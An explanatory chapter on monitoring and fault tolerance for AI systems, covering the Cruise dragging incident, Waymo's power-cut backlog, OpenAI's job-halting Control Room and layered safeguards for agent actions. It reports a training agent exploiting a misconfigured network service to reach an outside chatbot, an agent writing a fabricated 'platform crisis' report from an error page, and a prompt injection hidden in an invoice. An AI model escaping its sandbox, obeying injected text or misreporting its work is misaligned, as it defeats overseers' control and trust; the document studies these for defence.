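On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. She survived with severe injuries.

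The engineering firm Exponent analyzed the technical causes. Koopman used its findings to reconstruct the sequence of events.

| Time relative to impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.41 s | The Cruise car's software predicts a collision |
| −0.25 s | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
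| 0 s | The car hits her at 8.3 m/s, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car begins to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

Detection failed before the impact and again after it. Exponent found that the car would have avoided the woman completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane, but it sent the braking command about half a second later. After the impact, the software wrongly classified the run-over as a side collision. The car's body had blocked much of the laser sensors' view of her. A camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them.

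The reaction was also badly designed, because pulling over was safe only if the software had diagnosed the collision correctly. Staying put would have avoided the dragging whatever the diagnosis. Pulling over does make sense after a light side collision, because a car that stays in its lane blocks traffic, and Cruise was already in conflict with the city over cars that obstructed roads and emergency crews.

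Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote operator's approval before moving, because it had enough evidence that a pedestrian had been struck. Instead, it set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

A much cruder check ended the manoeuvre. It detected from a spinning wheel that the car wasn't moving as commanded, and triggered the final stop without the system recognising that a person was underneath. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

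### Waymo: the cars that waited for an answer

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at intersections without crossing, while others stopped in the middle of them.

Detection seems to have worked in this case. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation that their choice was safe. The power cut led to so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed cars added to the congestion.

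Suppose, for example, that ten operators each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. They can easily handle an ordinary day's ten requests a minute. But if a power cut causes 50 requests a minute, 60 cars will be waiting after two minutes, and the next car to send a request will wait three minutes for an answer.

The reaction failed because it depended on the cars' confirmation requests arriving no faster than staff could handle them. One power cut made many cars need help at once, which is a common-mode failure even though each car was working as designed. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

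Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This is a better remedy than hiring more operators, since a larger power cut could overwhelm them too. But it removes a check, so Waymo needs good evidence that the cars can cross safely without it.

During the power cut, Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. According to a legal analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Stopping each car safely may therefore be a poor reaction when a whole fleet is affected.

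### Reactions for language models and agents

A chatbot can reject an answer by refusing the request. Refusal prevents harm in that exchange, except when it denies help to someone with a legitimate need. The user can still rephrase the request and try again, and refusal does little once an agent has already acted.

A system can instead switch to a less capable model. For example, a user who asks about computer security might get help from a model that can explain a vulnerability but couldn't carry out a sophisticated attack. This is a sensible response to possible misuse but a poor one to prompt injection, because a weaker model may be easier to manipulate.

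Revoking access limits what an agent can do next. The service that grants access has to enforce the revocation, since an agent may ignore an instruction to stop using a password. The developer also has to cancel any access the agent has passed on to other agents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused all access that year to a model trained for long tasks, after seeing failures during limited internal use that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI then used those failures to build new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

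Rollback restores an earlier state, such as the version of a database saved before the agent changed it. The system must return to a point before the first harmful action, which may be long before the alarm. If the agent read an invoice containing a hidden malicious instruction at step 12 and the alarm came at step 40, undoing only step 40 leaves most of the damage in place. The agent's working memory needs restoring too, or the instruction will still be there when the agent restarts. Investigators should copy the logs before the rollback, because it may erase the evidence.

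### Halting a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company controls its most advanced models through alignment, sandboxing (restricting what a model can reach), safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. A separate document, OpenAI's *Control Room*, describes the central system for stopping research jobs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

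凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. The refusal can take effect up to 35 seconds late because the system briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI is working to eliminate this delay.

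This design doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation, or on researchers remembering to build a stop button into each program. It is also fail-safe. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns. This suits research, where an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time and money, but it wouldn't suit a model steering a vehicle.

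The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the time budget. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes an incident on September 20 in which an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

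OpenAI had announced a stricter rule in August for alerts about likely breaches of critical security boundaries. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. If the September alert fell under that rule, the response took several times longer than the rule allows. OpenAI has since made jobs stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, 日本時事新聞 reports. Automatic stopping is reasonable here because a false alarm wastes some training time, while a real escape could harm other people.

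Stopping a model's output may leave other processes running. If an agent has already started a program that copies files to another computer, that program can continue without the model. The system has to stop the program separately or cut its network connection.

### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent that sends one payment of 2,000 dollars every second reaches the daily limit of 20,000 dollars in ten seconds. A halt that takes 35 seconds would come too late. Rollback could correct the company's own accounts, but the recipient would still have the money. Publishing confidential data is even harder to reverse, because people who have read the data will still know it.

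The time budget for such actions ends when they take place, so they have to be checked first. For example, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI staff who use Codex, the company's coding agent, must by default use a feature called Auto-Review, which assesses potentially dangerous operations and refers them back to the user.

The Cruise car needed such a check before it pulled over, since no later reaction could reverse the injuries from the dragging.

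Checking every action in advance would slow an agent down and overload the people who approve its requests. Designers can reduce the number of checks by making more actions reversible. A bank connection could hold each payment for an hour before releasing it, and a file system could keep deleted files for 30 days. The delay gives monitors and people time to react, as long as the agent can't shorten it.

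## Measuring the mechanisms, alone and combined

Every alarm disrupts the system's work, whether by stopping a car or delaying a payment. A monitor that rejects every answer lets no errors through but makes the system useless, so engineers have to measure both the errors a monitor misses and the good answers it rejects.

### Four basic measures

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and a monitor rejects 150 of them:

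| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 830 | 20 | 850 |
| Rejected | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The residual error rate is the share of all cases in which a wrong answer still gets through, here 20 / 1,000 = 2 percent. The rejection rate is the share of all answers the monitor withholds, here 150 / 1,000 = 15 percent. Two ratios show how well the monitor chose what to reject:

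share of errors removed = 80 / 100 = 80 percent

share of rejections deserved = 80 / 150 = 53 percent

A monitor should beat chance on both the share of errors it removes and the share of its rejected answers that are wrong. Rejecting 150 of 1,000 answers at random would remove about 15 percent of the errors, and about 10 percent of the rejected answers would be wrong, because the model is wrong 10 percent of the time.

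The residual error rate can make a monitor look better than it is. Rejecting half of all answers at random halves the residual error rate, but the answers that get through are wrong as often as before. The error rate among accepted answers is therefore worth calculating too. In this example, it is 20 / 850 = 2.4 percent.

### Why detection accuracy misleads when failures are rare

Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of harmful requests to a chatbot and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. If half the requests in a test are harmful, 99.9 percent of its alarms are correct. But if only one request in 100,000 is harmful in real use, ten million requests include 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier catches 95. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are correct.

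If p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

Perfect detection would barely change the result. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Overall accuracy is even less informative. This classifier classifies about 99.9 percent of requests correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would be correct on about 99.999 percent.

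Whether 100 false alarms per catch is too many depends on the reaction. In ten million requests, 10,000 false alarms add little computation if each only sends the request to a slower classifier, but they are intolerable if each suspends the user's account.

### Nine classifiers that can reject

Khokhar and colleagues describe nine designs for a classifier that can reject an answer instead of giving it:

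| Design | When it rejects |
|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | The classifier's built-in checks show low trust in the answer |
| Watchdog timer | The classifier takes unusually long or finishes unusually fast |
| Input processor | An input monitor flags the data |
| Output processor | The answer's confidence is too low |
| Safety wrapper | A monitor of the input, the output or the classifier's internals finds a problem |
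| Recovery blocks | Every classifier in a sequence rejects |
| Voting | Too few classifiers agree |
| Weighted voting | Too few agree, with more reliable classifiers counting for more |
| Stacking | A final classifier, which reads the others' answers and trust scores, rejects |

The team tested seven of these mechanisms. They left out the self-checking design because common classifiers have no suitable built-in checks, and the watchdog timer because normal running times depend on the hardware.

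Three of their datasets are tables of measurements: network traffic with intrusions (CICIDS18), a computer system with software errors (ARANCINO), and metro equipment with air and oil leaks (MetroPT). The classifiers only had to label each record normal or anomalous. To simulate unknown inputs, the team removed three kinds of network attack, the errors of three software services, and the oil leak from the training data but kept them in the test data. These anomalies made up 20 percent of the test data for CICIDS18, 8 percent for ARANCINO and 12 percent for MetroPT.

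The table shows results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The input monitor was a separate tree-based classifier, and the output monitor rejected answers with confidence below 0.8. The safety wrapper rejected an answer if either monitor did.

| Data and monitor | Residual error rate | Rejection rate | Errors removed | Rejections deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions, none | 12.3% | 0% | – | – |
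| Intrusions, input | 2.6% | 22.2% | 79.3% | 44.1% |
| Intrusions, output | 12.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Intrusions, both | 2.5% | 22.3% | 79.3% | 43.9% |
| Metro, none | 12.6% | 0% | – | – |
| Metro, input | under 0.1% | 12.6% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Metro, both | under 0.1% | 12.6% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Software errors, none | 6.2% | 0% | – | – |
| Software errors, input | 1.8% | 6.6% | 70.3% | 66.1% |
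| Software errors, output | 5.6% | 2.9% | 9.8% | 21.2% |
| Software errors, both | 1.4% | 9.2% | 77.7% | 52.3% |

On the intrusion data, the two monitors together cut the errors from 12.3 to 2.5 percent, but they rejected more than a fifth of all answers, and most of the rejected answers were right. The input monitor accounted for nearly all of both effects. The output monitor hardly ever rejected anything because the forest was almost always more than 80 percent confident, even when it was wrong.

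On the metro data, the input monitor removed almost every error and rejected almost no correct answers, probably because the errors and the unknown inputs were nearly the same records. The forest was wrong on 12.6 percent of the test data. The unknown records, which came from the oil leak, made up 12 percent, and the monitor rejected all of them. On the intrusion data, the forest recognized many unknown attacks as anomalies. The monitor rejected 83 percent of the unknown attacks, or about 17 percent of the test data, but it rejected wrong answers on only about 10 percent of the test data, counting both known and unknown inputs. An input monitor is therefore most useful for a model that fails on unfamiliar inputs and does well on the rest.

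A monitor that works well with one model can also be nearly worthless with another. With a naive Bayes classifier, a simpler statistical model, the input monitor rejected the same 22.2 percent of the intrusion records but removed only 5.8 percent of the errors. The output monitor's effects at a threshold of 0.8 were equally uneven. A single decision tree always reported full confidence, so the monitor never rejected its answers. With logistic regression, another simple model, the monitor cut errors from 24.5 to 1.7 percent but rejected 62.1 percent of all answers.

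The team also tested neural networks on pictures of flowers, food and faces. Here the output monitor reduced errors more than an input monitor did. Averaged over the three sets, the output monitor rejected 32.7 percent of the answers of a network called DenseNet and left a residual error rate of 5.1 percent. The input monitor rejected only 3.2 percent and left 18.1 percent. The team also made unknown pictures by rotating, recolouring or otherwise altering a fifth of the test set, and the same input monitor reportedly rejected between 83 and 99 percent of these. But rejecting 83 percent of a fifth of the test set would already make the overall rejection rate about 17 percent, so this figure and the 3.2 percent can't come from the same mixture of pictures. The results on unknown pictures therefore need confirmation.

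### Voting, stacking and recovery blocks

Khokhar and colleagues then combined several monitored classifiers. Voting left the fewest errors overall, on both tabular and image data, but it also rejected many correct answers. Recovery blocks gave about as many correct answers as the plain random forest on the tabular data, and the version that could still reject answers turned many of the errors into rejections.

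Stacking was the only design that increased the number of correct answers. Its final classifier learned that a record the others reject is probably an anomaly, so it could report an anomaly instead of rejecting the record. This gave nearly perfect accuracy on the metro data. The method needs a task with only two classes, normal and anomalous. A rejected picture of a flower could belong to any of nine classes, and stacking did poorly on pictures.

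The designs differed most in how many unknown records they rejected:

| Design | Intrusions | Software errors | Metro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 83% | 82% | 100% |
| Weighted voting | 78% | 49% | 98% |
| Recovery blocks, four classifiers | 73% | 48% | 98% |
| Recovery blocks with a fifth that never rejects | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stacking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two designs that let every unknown record through did so for different reasons. The longer chain of recovery blocks ended in the decision tree, which always has full confidence. When the other four classifiers rejected a record, the tree still classified it, so the chain could never reject a record. Stacking also classified every record, but all the unknown records in these datasets were anomalies, so labelling them as anomalies was correct. Stacking would mislabel a harmless unknown record, such as traffic from a newly installed program.

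### From errors to accidents

Counting errors treats every error as equally dangerous. A missed pedestrian on the pavement then counts as much as one in front of the car, and a false alarm costs one answer even if it brings the car to a halt. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose scoring what happens to the whole system. Each situation gets a safety score S and a mission score M, which measures progress with the task. Averaged over many situations, these give three measures:

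safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(with a perfect model) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard from the model's errors. If the safety score is 0 for an uncaught error and 1 otherwise, residual hazard equals the residual error rate. If the mission score is 0 for a correct answer that the monitor rejects and 1 otherwise, the availability cost is the share of all answers that the monitor wrongly rejects.

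The team used a driving simulator to show how much the choice of scores matters. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car braked if its detector found the pedestrian or a monitor raised an alarm. The monitor checked for low contrast in the picture and for detections that appeared too suddenly. The team ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, rain and sensor noise.

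| What the scores measure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the detector in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little downside when scored on the detector's errors, but it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80 percent when scored on what happened on the road. Most frames have no bearing on a collision, so catching errors in them prevents no accidents. Driving time fell because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A real car could set off again, so the 80 percent overstates the loss, but a monitor's ranking could still easily change between the two ways of scoring. Ferreira and colleagues point out that simulators suit this kind of evaluation because developers can replay the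 same scene with and without the monitor.

False alarms can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a drone that chooses a place for an emergency landing, with a monitor that re-examines each candidate site in finer detail. The monitor removed 80 percent of the hazard when measured site by site, but only about a third when measured by where the drone landed. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be above a road.

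### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used these measures to test how well the design-domain monitor, the unfamiliar-input monitor and the box monitor around their runway detector work together. Each picture either passed or failed, so safety gain here is the share of pictures with a caught error, and availability cost is the share with a needless rejection.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
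|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Design domain and unfamiliar input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| Design domain and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| Unfamiliar input and box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors. Their separate gains add up to 12.7 percent and their combined gain is 9.7 percent, so the monitors mostly caught different errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other.

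The result looks much weaker when compared with chance. Together the monitors rejected 9.7 + 31.1 = 40.8 percent of all pictures. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 40.8 percent of the errors, for a safety gain of 8.2 percent, compared with the monitors' 9.7. The pictures that got through were still wrong 17.7 percent of the time, compared with 20.2 percent without any monitor. Only the box monitor was clearly better than chance on its own, with a gain of 4.0 percent compared with 2.1 for random rejection. The small overlap doesn't prove much either, because three monitors that rejected pictures at random would also mostly catch different errors.

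This is a slightly unfair test of the design-domain monitor, which isn't meant to predict the network's errors. The unfamiliar-input monitor also did better when the team corrupted the pictures. With heavy artificial noise, it caught every error, but only by rejecting every picture. It also rejected nearly every picture with light noise, although the detector was still right on 68 percent of them. With moderate frosted blur, it caught fewer than a sixth of the errors. Dario and colleagues judge that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical systems.

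### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of errors will together miss 1 percent only if the second misses just 10 percent of the errors the first one missed. Usually it misses more of them, because those errors tend to be the hard ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) explains that the formula given earlier for the double faults of two models also applies to two safeguards.

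In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this for safeguards that check the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The other four were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Misses of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
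|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Adding a second language model still halved the number of misses, but an engineer who multiplied the rates would have expected it to remove nine tenths of them. The correlation between the two models' misses works out at about 0.43. Yang also converts such results into the number of independent layers that would have the same effect:

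n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two language models, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = 1.3, so the second model was worth about a third of an independent layer. The rules and a language model together were worth about two full layers. This pair missed only seven actions, so the true joint rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6 percent, but that is still well below the rate for two models.

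The rules probably did well partly because they work so differently from a language model and partly because their developers had tuned them on some of these test actions. The rules missed 52.9 percent of a separate set of actions, which mostly involved cloud services and other areas they didn't target. On that set, the overlap between the rules' misses and a model's was about halfway between what independent misses would produce and complete overlap. None of the tests included an attacker who adapts. An attacker who knows both safeguards would look for actions that get past both.

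How well a safeguard performs on its own is a surprisingly poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards. Yang added a further safeguard to each of the four possible panels of three language models and counted the extra dangerous actions it stopped across all four.

| Added safeguard | Misses alone | Extra actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra set for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
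| A fourth language model | 13.3% | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra cloud rules made the rule set a fifth better when it was tested alone, but they stopped nothing that the panels had missed. A developer who tested only the rules would have counted the additions as progress.

The counts also depend on how referrals are scored, where a safeguard refers an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. The table counts a referral as a miss. If a referral counts as a catch, the rules add 31 actions and a fourth language model adds 21, so most of the rules' advantage disappears. One of the models referred 47 of the 560 actions, and changing how referrals counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. Counting referrals as catches is fair only if someone is there to review them and usually decides correctly.

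False alarms add up because a harmless action is blocked if any safeguard flags it. Making safeguards more diverse therefore helps them catch more errors but also produces more false alarms, as it did with the runway monitors.

### When the monitor itself fails

All these measurements assume that the monitor is running as designed. A broken monitor often raises no alarms, and so does a working monitor when nothing is wrong. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes this problem from the inside. Wu runs an agent system that produces daily reports, and had found that it sometimes turned an internal error into a fluent, believable text. Once it received an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist. Wu built a monitor that reads the finished reports, using simple rules first and a language model if a rule raises an alarm, and kept a log of the monitor's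 own silent failures. There were ten by August 2026, including these:

| What went wrong | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor scanned three disabled jobs and logged success | 5 days | Its report mentioned an outdated warning, and a person traced the data |
| It read only the start of a document and reported that the document was cut off | 1 report | A person looked at the document |
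| Its own test programs wrote invented failures into the real records | About 2 months | Wu examined the data before activating the alarms |
| The program that started it never loaded the setting that activates alarms | Since installation | Wu checked the setting before relying on it |
| It delivered its alarms after the system had prepared the quality score they were meant to affect | 1 day | A code review |
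| If it failed to save its report, it would record its status as "ok" | Unknown | A code review |

The monitor's ordinary operation exposed none of the ten faults. People found them by checking its claims, its code and its connections to other programs. The log covers a single system, but these are ordinary software faults that could occur around any monitor. Two of them broke the link between detection and reaction but left detection intact, so a test of the detector alone would not reveal them.

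Later code reviews found the same kind of fault in other checks. A program that checked a log for tampering returned "ok" even if someone had deleted the whole log. A scan for leaked passwords gave the same reassuring message whether it had found nothing or had failed to run. An alert for a complete loss of the language model searched for a message that the monitored program had never written, and its test passed because the test supplied the message. The reviewers found these faults by asking what each check would output if the thing it was checking had already failed.

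A period without alarms doesn't show whether a monitor works. Wu's monitor raised no alarms during its first 12 recorded days with alarms active. The share of its alarms that were correct was therefore 0 / 0, which is undefined, and Wu had committed in advance to reporting it that way. Reporting 12 days without a false alarm would also have been accurate, but it could have suggested that the monitor worked.

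### Testing monitors with injected faults

With fault injection, engineers don't have to wait for a real failure. They introduce a fault and check whether the system detects it. They can put the fault in the data, the monitor, or the connection between the monitor and the reaction.

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, built 79 test sets from pictures of traffic signs and everyday objects, adding noise, snow, fog, severe sensor failures, adversarial changes and new kinds of object. They tested three monitors, one each for the network's input, activations and output, after tuning them only on familiar pictures. Overall, the monitors did no better than a random one at detecting the altered pictures, with some exceptions, such as the input monitor's good results with heavy snow on traffic signs.

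The team also measured how much the monitors worsened decisions on familiar pictures, using a score that is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for random ones. The network alone scored 0.96 on traffic signs. Adding a monitor that could cancel its answers lowered the score to between 0.50 and 0.64. The network was small and newer monitors are better, but the experiment shows why a test with injected faults also needs many undamaged pictures.

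Wu tested whether a monitor's rules were needed by switching them off. For each of six recorded failures that the monitor was supposed to catch, a test program disabled the rule responsible and ran the monitor again. If the monitor had still caught the failure, either the rule was unnecessary or the test was measuring something else. All six failures got through, so the monitor needed those rules to catch them. Wu had good reason to check, having once found that 67 other checks in the system had been running empty commands for months.

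Such a test covers only faults that somebody has thought of. Wu's rules caught all six known failures and wrongly flagged none of four good reports, but they missed all four failures of new kinds. Of the 24 past incidents that Wu had labelled, 16 left no trace in the text of any report, including cases where programs had stopped without a message, so a monitor that reads reports could not have found them.

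To test the payment agent's whole chain, a company could periodically submit an invoice with a wrong account number and confirm that the bank connection refuses the payment and that a clerk receives the alert. The company should then switch off the supervisor and confirm that all payments stop. The second test is needed because the first, however often it succeeds, doesn't show what the system does without the supervisor.

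## How designers choose among the mechanisms

A system with every available mechanism would be slow, expensive and full of false alarms. Designers therefore need to start from the accidents the system could cause, because a monitor that does well in tests may guard against failures that harm nobody. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. List the hazards. The car could hit a pedestrian, or brake hard for nothing with a truck close behind. The payment agent could pay a fraudster, or pay the same invoice twice.
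2. Trace each hazard to the classes of failure that could cause it. The car might hit a pedestrian because the camera froze, because the network missed an ordinary pedestrian, or because someone used a daylight system at night.
3. For each cause, ask what the system can observe and how soon. Time stamps reveal a frozen camera within a fraction of a second, but a missed pedestrian may leave no sign in the network's output.
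4. Pick the simplest mechanism that can use the observation in time.
5. Check the chosen mechanisms together for shared causes of failure, for delay (detection and reaction must fit the time budget), and for cost, including false alarms.

Designers often return to an earlier step after the final checks. If the radar and the camera turn out to share a power supply, for example, the car needs another supply or another way to find obstacles.

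### The selection rule in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, offers a rule for picking the mechanism. Riccardo Mariani presented a sharper version with Takashi Egawa while the report was still a draft. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, distinguish three situations:

- **A safe backup exists.** Engineers can build a safe action without AI, even if it performs worse than the model. The system should detect unsafe conditions and switch to the backup, which may be as simple as turning off the power.
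- **Engineers can determine a safe set of actions.** A supervisor should keep the AI component within that set.
- **Neither is available.** The system needs several learned models, a voter or another way to combine their outputs, and a "safety reserve".

Egawa and Mariani don't define the reserve. It could be a margin for the errors that get past the vote. For instance, if three models estimate that an obstacle is 40 metres away, the car might plan for a distance of 32 metres.

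Designers can reasonably treat redundancy as the last resort, because a vote among learned models depends on most of them being right. A verified backup or a supervisor can keep the system safe even when the model is wrong.

In the published report, ISO/IEC asks designers only to consider redundancy, and says that the three solutions can coexist or that one may be enough. This less strict version is more realistic, because the car and the payment agent both need a mixture of solutions.

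### Cases the rule doesn't settle

A safe backup is of little use if the system can't detect when to switch to it. The payment agent's backup is to hold a payment for a clerk. But holding only the fraudulent payments would require a detector that recognizes forged invoices, and a good forgery looks like a real invoice. Limiting payments to a list of approved suppliers doesn't require such a detector, so the designer should start with that safe set of actions even though a backup exists.

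A backup may be safe only in some situations. Braking to a stop is usually safe on a quiet street but not on a railway crossing. For systems with inertia, ISO/IEC says that the decision to switch to the backup must come while the system can still reach a safe state. The designer therefore has to check the backup in every situation where an alarm could occur.

Sometimes engineers know which actions are safe but can't measure what they need to restrict the system to those actions. If a car can find the nearest obstacle only with a camera and a neural network, the designer has to combine supervision of the car's actions with redundant perception.

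Limits can also be so tight that the AI component becomes pointless. ISO/IEC warns that simple output limits can make a model behave like the limiter. Suppose a model optimizes a battery's charging current, and engineers can show that a current is safe only if it is between 10 and 11 amps. A controller that always supplies 10 amps would do nearly as well and be much easier to verify.

The hardest cases have neither a backup nor a known safe set. For example, a model might choose drug doses for an unconscious patient whose blood pressure is falling. Giving nothing could be fatal, and the safe dose depends on facts about the patient that the model has to infer. Under the rule, the designer would use redundant models here, although voting gives the weakest guarantee because the models may share errors. Changing the task is often better. A doctor could set a permitted range for the dose, which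 creates a safe set, or approve each dose, which creates a backup if the doctor can respond in time. If neither is practical, the designer should consider not using AI for the task.

### Matching monitors to failures

When the rule leads to detecting a problem and switching, the designer needs a detector that suits the failure. Schotschneider and colleagues listed 16 published methods for monitoring perception networks and summarized which failures the different types address, with more ticks for better coverage:

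| What the monitor reads | Errors on familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Internal activations | ✓✓ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✓ |
| Output | ✓ | ✓✓ | ✓ |

The ticks are a rough guide to the research, not detection rates. Ten of the 16 methods are designed to detect some kind of unfamiliar input, while only three are designed to detect wrong answers or missed objects more generally. A designer whose model fails mostly on ordinary pictures therefore has fewer methods to choose from than the table suggests.

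Activation monitors get the most ticks for every type of failure, but they need access to the network's internals. Schotschneider and colleagues add that these monitors often need a lot of computation. The box monitors described earlier, however, need very little. Output monitors are simpler, but they can miss errors when a network is confident and wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

The survey concludes that no single monitor covers all the risks and recommends combining several. For traffic signs, one of the 16 methods combines checks for adversarial changes, low confidence and unusual saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. Another model then uses these results to predict whether the network is likely to fail. The designer has to test that model too, since it can also make mistakes.

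The table has no column for hardware faults or for use outside the operational design domain (ODD). Conventional checks on memory, timing and operating conditions are usually the best starting point for both.

### What practitioners use

Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed five software architects in October 2020 and found that they preferred simpler mechanisms than those in most research papers. The architects worked for Finnish companies and had experience in areas such as media, banking and telecommunications. The interviewers asked them about a list of techniques from the literature and invited them to add their own.

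| Technique | What the architects reported |
|---|---|
| Limits on inputs | Rarely used, and wrong assumptions can block valid data |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | One had used it and valued it mainly for finding new training data |
| Limits on outputs | More useful than limits on inputs, but too many restrict the model |
| Tracking inputs over time | All five brought it up, although it wasn't on the list |
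| Activation monitors | One had knowingly used them and found them laborious |
| Voting | Four had seen it used, and they were mostly satisfied with the results |
| Backup models | Somewhat useful if the system can detect the main model's errors |

Tracking inputs means comparing their statistics, such as average and spread, with those of earlier data. The architects also recommended tracking outputs. If a model that used to approve half of loan applications starts approving all of them, something has probably changed. Both checks help developers decide when to retrain a model, but neither stops an individual wrong answer, such as a car's failure to detect a pedestrian.

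Cost limited the use of redundancy. Maintaining even one model can be endless work, and many companies can't afford several. Two architects preferred a method called a multi-armed bandit, in which the system tries several models and gradually sends more inputs to the most successful. This works for recommending products, because a bad recommendation does little harm and customers' clicks quickly show which model is better. It doesn't suit medical devices, because finding out which model makes more mistakes would mean testing them on patients, who could be harmed.

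Myllyaho and colleagues conclude that nearly every system should have some simple fallback, such as ignoring a bad result or alerting a person. They interviewed only five architects, who gave few examples from life-critical systems, so the interviews mainly show what commercial teams found worth paying for. The architects also reported that customers often didn't know enough to ask for fault tolerance, and that raising it too early could intimidate them. Low use of a mechanism may therefore reflect low demand rather than poor performance.

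### Sharing safety requirements between the model and its guards

After choosing the mechanisms, the designer has to decide which parts of the system must meet each safety requirement. Suppose the car must not hit a pedestrian in its lane. An emergency brake can meet most of this requirement. But if the brake can't detect a cyclist crossing from the side, the network still has to avoid that cyclist, and developers have to show that it does so well enough.

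The brake's reliability determines how often the network may fail. Suppose the company accepts at most one collision in 10 million hours, and the brake fails in one of every 1,000 dangerous situations. If the brake and the network fail independently, the network may cause at most one dangerous situation in 10,000 hours.

Now suppose that 2 percent of those situations have a cause that also disables the brake, such as heavy spray that blinds both the camera and the laser. The chance that the brake fails when the car needs it becomes

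0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021

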